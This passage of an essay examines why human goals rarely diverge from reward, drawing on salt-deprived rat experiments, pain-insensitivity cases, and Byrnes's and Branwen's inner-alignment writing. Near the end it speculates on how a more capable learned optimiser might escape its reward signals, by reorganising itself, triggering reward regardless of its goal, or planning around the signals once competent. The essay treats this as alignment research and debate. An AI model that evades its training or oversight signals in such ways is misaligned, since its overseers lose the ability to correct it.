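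Scholl's main doubt was that the inner learner might come to pursue a proxy, its own estimates of reward, which could drift away from reward itself. If the marrow grower feels he has succeeded whenever a marrow gains another kilo, losing the show may hardly affect him. Sotala accepted that correction would be slower the more structure the inner learner had built up, and might sometimes come too late to be useful. He was also less sure of his argument because sexual fetishes seldom go away.

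His account predicts that people will often be too well adapted to their old circumstances but still able to change. He thought this was true of people who practise a skill in one setting and have to relearn parts of it in another. Many older people also have habits that suit the society they grew up in better than the present one, but can still change them.

The mouse experiments by Hattori and colleagues, published three years after the discussion, roughly fit Sotala's timescale, because the slower kind of learning took days to weeks. But these mice found out within seconds whether they had chosen correctly, and they did so hundreds of times. A cook gets feedback less often, and a marrow grower hardly ever gets any. Fast correction probably explains why people soon drop goals that visibly keep failing, but it explains much less about what happens to goals that people seldom get to test.

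### Whether the cortex can escape dopamine

Demski suggested that severe divergence might be rare because the prefrontal cortex cannot escape dopamine's influence. Dopamine keeps changing the cortex's connections, so a way of thinking that repeatedly leads to low reward should gradually weaken. Demski wasn't certain of this, since an ascetic can arrange his life so that giving in to temptation feels worse than resisting it.

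Scholl shared the hunch that something of this kind protects people, but he was confused about how it would work. He thought that if the cortex were trying to escape supervision, it could probably find a fairly easy way. It might reorganise itself so that dopamine no longer responded to the relevant activity, or learn to send signals that triggered reward regardless of which goal it was pursuing.

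Byrnes's essay *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020) explains why supervision is difficult. The neurons that represent a learned idea are in different places in each person, so the genome can't connect a reward circuit directly to the idea of a spider. But the genome can build a crude visual detector in the midbrain that reacts to dark, scuttling things, and the cortex can then learn to associate spiders with a racing heart.

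People can also learn to overcome this reaction. Byrnes suggests that in exposure therapy, the cortex may learn to call up a feeling of safety just as the alarm begins, which stops the alarm from developing. He has since changed his mind about parts of the mechanism. But if something like it is right, the cortex can already control an innate reaction that was supposed to train it, which is a small-scale version of what Scholl feared.

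More ordinary methods give people only limited control over their reward signals. Byrnes describes nearly every productivity hack as a scheme to manipulate one's own future reward signals. A student who allows herself a biscuit after each page of an essay is using such a scheme, but it works only because her brain still rewards her for eating biscuits.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment on rats tests more directly whether learned values can shut out innate ones. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, a tube soon squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Pressing the lever did nothing. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After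 at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been in this state, and they had always found such strong brine disgusting. The next day, the researchers showed them the levers without squirting anything into their mouths.

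The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, and all stayed within 8 centimetres of it. The drugs hadn't simply made the rats more excitable, because the rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

Later that day, the researchers gave the rats the brine again. Facial signs of liking were about 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Offered a weaker salt solution overnight, the rats drank about 21 millilitres, when they normally drank less than 3. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong brine since the day of the test.

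The simple prediction-error formula can't explain this. Suppose the brine is normally worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever has a learned value of about −0.99. Showing the lever without brine can only move that value towards 0. Even if the rats had tasted the brine again and found it worth +1, the formula would have required seven pairings to raise the lever's value above 0, whereas the rats needed none.

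Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how much it wants something when it meets a cue for it, by combining what it has learned with the body's current state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, an earlier paper, models wanting in the same way and also applies the model to amphetamine, which can make a cue for sugar more attractive. Drugs can therefore act through the same mechanism that lets a bodily need override learned values.

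Dopamine seems to be involved. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When salt-deprived rats saw the lever, Fos rose by more than 450 per cent in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, and by 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens. Salt deprivation without the lever had a smaller effect, in fewer regions. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those for sugar.

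These results support Demski's view. The rats had thoroughly learned to associate the lever with something unpleasant, but that learning made no difference once their bodies needed salt.

### Immediate needs and distant plans

Byrnes first interpreted the experiment as a success in inner alignment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). A rat's survival may depend on seeking salt when its body is short of it, and evolution had given these rats that goal before they needed it. Byrnes now considers the 2020 essay confused in places and recommends a later one, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

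In the later account, the lever makes the learning subsystem predict salt both before and after the injection. The innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem simply respond to that prediction differently. As a rough formula,

value of the lever = w × strength of the salt prediction

where w is negative in a well-fed rat and positive in one that needs salt. Experience determines the prediction, and evolution determined how w depends on the body. Byrnes admits that there could be another explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point in their lives and eaten slightly salty food, so they could have learned something relevant after all. He thinks this is less likely.

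Byrnes compares the salt study with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which thirst gave a different result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The others pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't realise that sugar water would be especially good now.

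Byrnes thinks the difference may come from timing. In the salt experiment, the brine arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that specific predictions, such as "salt is coming", reach the innate circuits only when the outcome is very close, while the general prediction of reward starts much earlier in a plan. This matches the behaviour of some rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When full, they still pressed it eagerly but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

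Dickinson once noticed the same thing in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because in people at least some of these predictions seem to reach further ahead. After gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt sick at the idea of going back.

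This limits what the salt experiment can show about human goals. Dickinson set out to find a fruit that would turn out to make him gag, because the nausea came too late to influence his plan. Similarly, if a man plans to move to another country in ten years, his innate reactions to living there may have little influence on him until he arrives.

The rats' behaviour also involved little planning, since nibbling the lever had never produced salt and couldn't have. The experiment shows that an innate need can instantly make a learned cue attractive, but not that such a need can redirect a planner who is looking for new ways to reach a distant goal. The inability to escape from dopamine therefore better explains why people seldom ignore urgent bodily needs than why they seldom waste decades.

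### Pain that planning cannot switch off

Pain could limit the damage in a cruder way. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that many systems combine a fast, clever learner with a slow, crude check that the learner can't override. A company can judge its plans by how many people use its website each day, but it will go bankrupt if it never makes a profit. He thinks pain is a similar check on people.

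He starts by asking why pain has to hurt. A brain could treat an injury as information, like a warning on a computer screen that the user can read and close. He answers that people would close the warning whenever their plans seemed important enough, and their plans are often wrong. When running across a desert to an oasis is the right choice, a person might do better if the burning sand felt pleasant. But then nothing would make her turn back if the oasis had dried up or the sand was hotter than she thought.

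Under the formula, pain can make a plan's value negative. Suppose someone expects a plan to bring a reward of 10 each time he tries it, but it brings nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the plan's value falls towards 0 without ever going below it, so he might carry on if he has nothing better to do. If each attempt also causes pain worth −3, the value falls towards −3 instead and becomes negative after 14 attempts, at which point he would rather do nothing.

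People can still choose to bear pain, as they do when they go to the gym, hold still for a vaccination or, in rare emergencies, cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. But they can't stop the pain from hurting just by deciding that it's worth bearing.

Branwen describes how the surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to develop artificial pain for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Brand's gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned patients when they were about to hurt themselves, but the patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, Brand saw patients turn them off, do the dangerous thing and turn them back on. This fits Branwen's argument closely, since the patients knew about the danger and still switched off the signal when it got in their way.

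People who have never felt pain provide another test. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six members of three families in northern Pakistan with a mutation that prevents pain. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and two had lost part of the tongue. Most had fractures or bone infections that doctors discovered only later, because they caused no pain. The researchers had first heard of the condition there through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals for street audiences. He died on or before his 14th birthday, after jumping off a roof.

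Survival is harder to measure because the condition is so rare. According to an estimate from the 1990s, about a fifth of children with one form of it die by the age of three. But these children also can't sweat, and the deaths in that estimate are from overheating, so we can learn little from them about the value of pain.

Milder cases suggest that even a little pain can protect people from a lot of harm. Branwen discusses the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly. They have had broken bones and scars, but have avoided the worst injuries. He also mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels very little pain. She often burns or cuts herself doing housework and put off treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late, but she has lived into her seventies.

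These cases are good evidence that pain protects the body, but weaker evidence that it protects people from divergent goals, because a toddler who bites through her tongue isn't pursuing a goal by doing so. The boy in the street is more relevant, because he had presumably learned that stabbing himself drew a crowd, and he felt no pain that would have made him stop. For most children, the pain would far outweigh any applause.

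Pain doesn't discourage people from pursuing goals that injure no one, such as memorising old railway timetables, but Branwen suggests that mental fatigue may. On one theory, concentrating on anything for a long time becomes steadily more unpleasant, which makes people stop and consider what else they could be doing. Branwen calls procrastination a psychic version of pain. If he is right, boredom would somewhat limit even a harmless obsession, if the person finds it boring.

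Hunger is also an imperfect barrier, since some hunger strikers and some people with anorexia resist it until they die. Branwen contrasts hunger with breathing, which nobody can give up by an act of will. The most reliable protection may come from functions that planning can't control at all.

### Designs that evolution removed

Evolution could have produced all of these protections by eliminating brains that lacked them. Suppose two variants of the brain differ only in that one makes people slightly more likely to die for some strange goal before they have children. If the extra risk is s, that variant's numbers relative to the other's are multiplied by 1 − s each generation.

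| Extra risk of dying before having children | Generations until the variant is a thousandth as common, relative to its rival | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | About 1,650 |
| 2% | 342 | About 8,550 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | About 173,000 |

Designs that often fail in this way should therefore disappear quickly by evolutionary standards. A design that kills one person in a thousand could last much longer, particularly if new mutations kept producing it or if it also made people a little cleverer.

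The salt experiment gives an example of inherited protection. The rats responded correctly the first time they needed salt. A rat that had to discover that need by trial and error might die before it found any salt.

This explanation predicts that people will be least protected from things that didn't exist while their brains were evolving. Electrodes and purified drugs fit the prediction, since both can take over people's lives. Natural selection also protects only against failures that reduce the number of descendants. A man who raises four children and then spends thirty unhappy years on an impossible invention may still have been successful in evolutionary terms. So inherited structure can explain why few people die young for strange goals, but not why few people waste their later lives, if that is true.

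Survivorship bias also weakens human survival as evidence that severe divergence is rare. If a thousand animal lineages each evolved the ability to plan, and 990 died out because their planners acquired absurd goals, anyone who later wondered why planning seems so safe would have to belong to one of the other ten. They would see the same history of survival whether brains like theirs usually succeed or almost always fail.

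Cannell points out that archaeologists have found no ruins left by clever animals that stopped reproducing. This only partly answers the objection, because a lineage that failed early would have left some bones but no ruins. Still, researchers can directly measure how rarely people diverge severely today, and the objection doesn't cast doubt on that. It only means that we can't tell from the human case how hard it was to reach that low rate, or how often a newly designed mind would turn out as well.

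### Limited power and other people

One person can't do much with a strange goal. If a plumber comes to care only about covering his town in blue tiles, he can tile his own house. But he has only 24 hours in a day, and tiling the rest of the town would take money, materials and other people's permission.

Other people may also keep divergence from becoming severe by punishing someone who pursues a goal at their expense. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported an experiment in which 240 students played a game in groups of four. Each student could keep some money or put it into a fund that benefited the group. When students could pay to fine one another, 84 per cent did so at least once, mostly to punish people who had contributed little. Contributions were much higher when fines were possible. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could expect to gain later from having punished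 someone.

This kind of enforcement could work together with fast correction. The marrow grower hears from the judges only once a year, but his wife may criticise him every evening. If people find disapproval innately unpleasant, her criticism makes him feel bad immediately about behaviour whose other bad consequences are distant.

However, other people enforce whatever they approve of. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from a similar game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants also punished people who had been more generous than they were. A group can even push its members towards an extreme, as some hunger strikers' comrades probably did by admiring them.

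Branwen gives reasons to doubt that traditions have evolved to prevent such disasters. Cultures seldom die out, and their customs change quickly, so selection between cultures has little chance to remove harmful customs. Neighbours may protect people more through everyday complaints than through old traditions.

Both limits are weaker for powerful people. King Ludwig II of Bavaria spent a fortune on fairy-tale castles that an ordinary Bavarian with the same taste could not have built, and he kept borrowing as his debts grew. In 1886, his ministers had him declared insane and removed him from power.

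Ludwig evidently enjoyed his castles, so his story doesn't establish that his goals had diverged from reward. It does show how much more harm an unusual goal can do when the person pursuing it has money and few people dare to refuse him. But limited power mainly protects other people. A person needs no resources to stop eating, so limited power does little to explain why people so rarely destroy themselves.

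### How the explanations fit together

| Explanation | What it could prevent | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast correction | Goals that fail often and visibly | Mice that learned over weeks how to use rewards | Proxies, and goals that reality seldom tests |
| No escape from dopamine | Ignoring urgent bodily needs | The salt-deprived rats | Plans whose results are far away |
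| Pain | Plans that injure the body | Brand's patients, and people who can't feel pain | Goals that don't hurt, and people determined enough to bear pain |
| Inherited structure | Failures that often kill people before they have children | The rats' correct response to a new need | Rare or late failures, and dangers that are new |
| Limited power and other people | Harm to others, and obvious extremes | The experiments with fines | Private harm, and groups that admire extremes |

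These explanations can all be true. Inherited structure conflicts least with the others, because evolution had to produce the reward circuits and the capacity for pain. Fast correction also depends on the cortex being unable to escape dopamine, since a planner that had escaped would receive no corrections.

Pain has to work differently from the rest of reward learning. If people could easily learn from repeated experience not to mind a burn, pain would soon stop protecting them. Brains therefore seem to combine values that change quickly with a few innate reactions that hardly change. Other people can add to the penalties for pursuing a bad goal, or they can help protect the goal from correction, as some religious communities may do.

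None of these explanations would rule out a divergent goal that is painless, socially acceptable, seldom tested and harmless until after a person has had children. Most of the evidence also comes from rats, mice and unusual patients, so it can't show how much each explanation matters in ordinary people's lives.

### If the planner became more capable

Scholl suspected that whatever ties the cortex to dopamine would weaken as the inner optimiser became more powerful. A more powerful optimiser would be more likely to find a trick such as triggering reward regardless of its goal. Fast correction would then stop working, and the optimiser would be able to escape. He offered this as an intuition, and neither he nor Sotala had evidence about brains more capable than human ones.

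In a discussion of Byrnes's steered optimisers, a commenter suggested that a misaligned learner might make a clumsy attempt to escape its reward signals while it was still weak, because the signals would keep changing its goals until it got rid of them. Byrnes replied that this would be good news, but he wouldn't rely on it. The learner might take a long time to understand what the signals were, and by then it might be competent enough to plan around them.

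Human development looks more like Byrnes's version. A girl can plan a birthday party years before she learns that her brain has a reward system. But understanding the system doesn't give people much control over it. Even a neuroscientist can't decide to find burns pleasant, so people may be limited more by their tools than by their intelligence.

Branwen makes a related argument that people need pain because they plan too badly and have too much to learn in one lifetime. This implies that a much better planner would need pain less, though he doesn't argue that letting such a planner switch pain off would be safe. Brand's patients could silence a warning but were no better than anyone else at judging when to do so.

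None of these writers works out how greater ability would affect the other two explanations. Limited power would presumably matter less if ability brought money and influence. Inherited structure might also matter less, because natural selection would take many generations to respond to new ways of going wrong.

But a more capable person might not want to escape. The commenter said he thinks of his reward signals as his true values. If he imagined an endless cake in an endless forest, he would accept that the real thing might feel empty, and he would trust that feeling over his earlier guess. Byrnes feels this way about some of his goals but not others. He wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate. But if trying to make the world a better place ever stopped feeling fulfilling, he would be willing to vow today to alter his brain until it felt fulfilling again.
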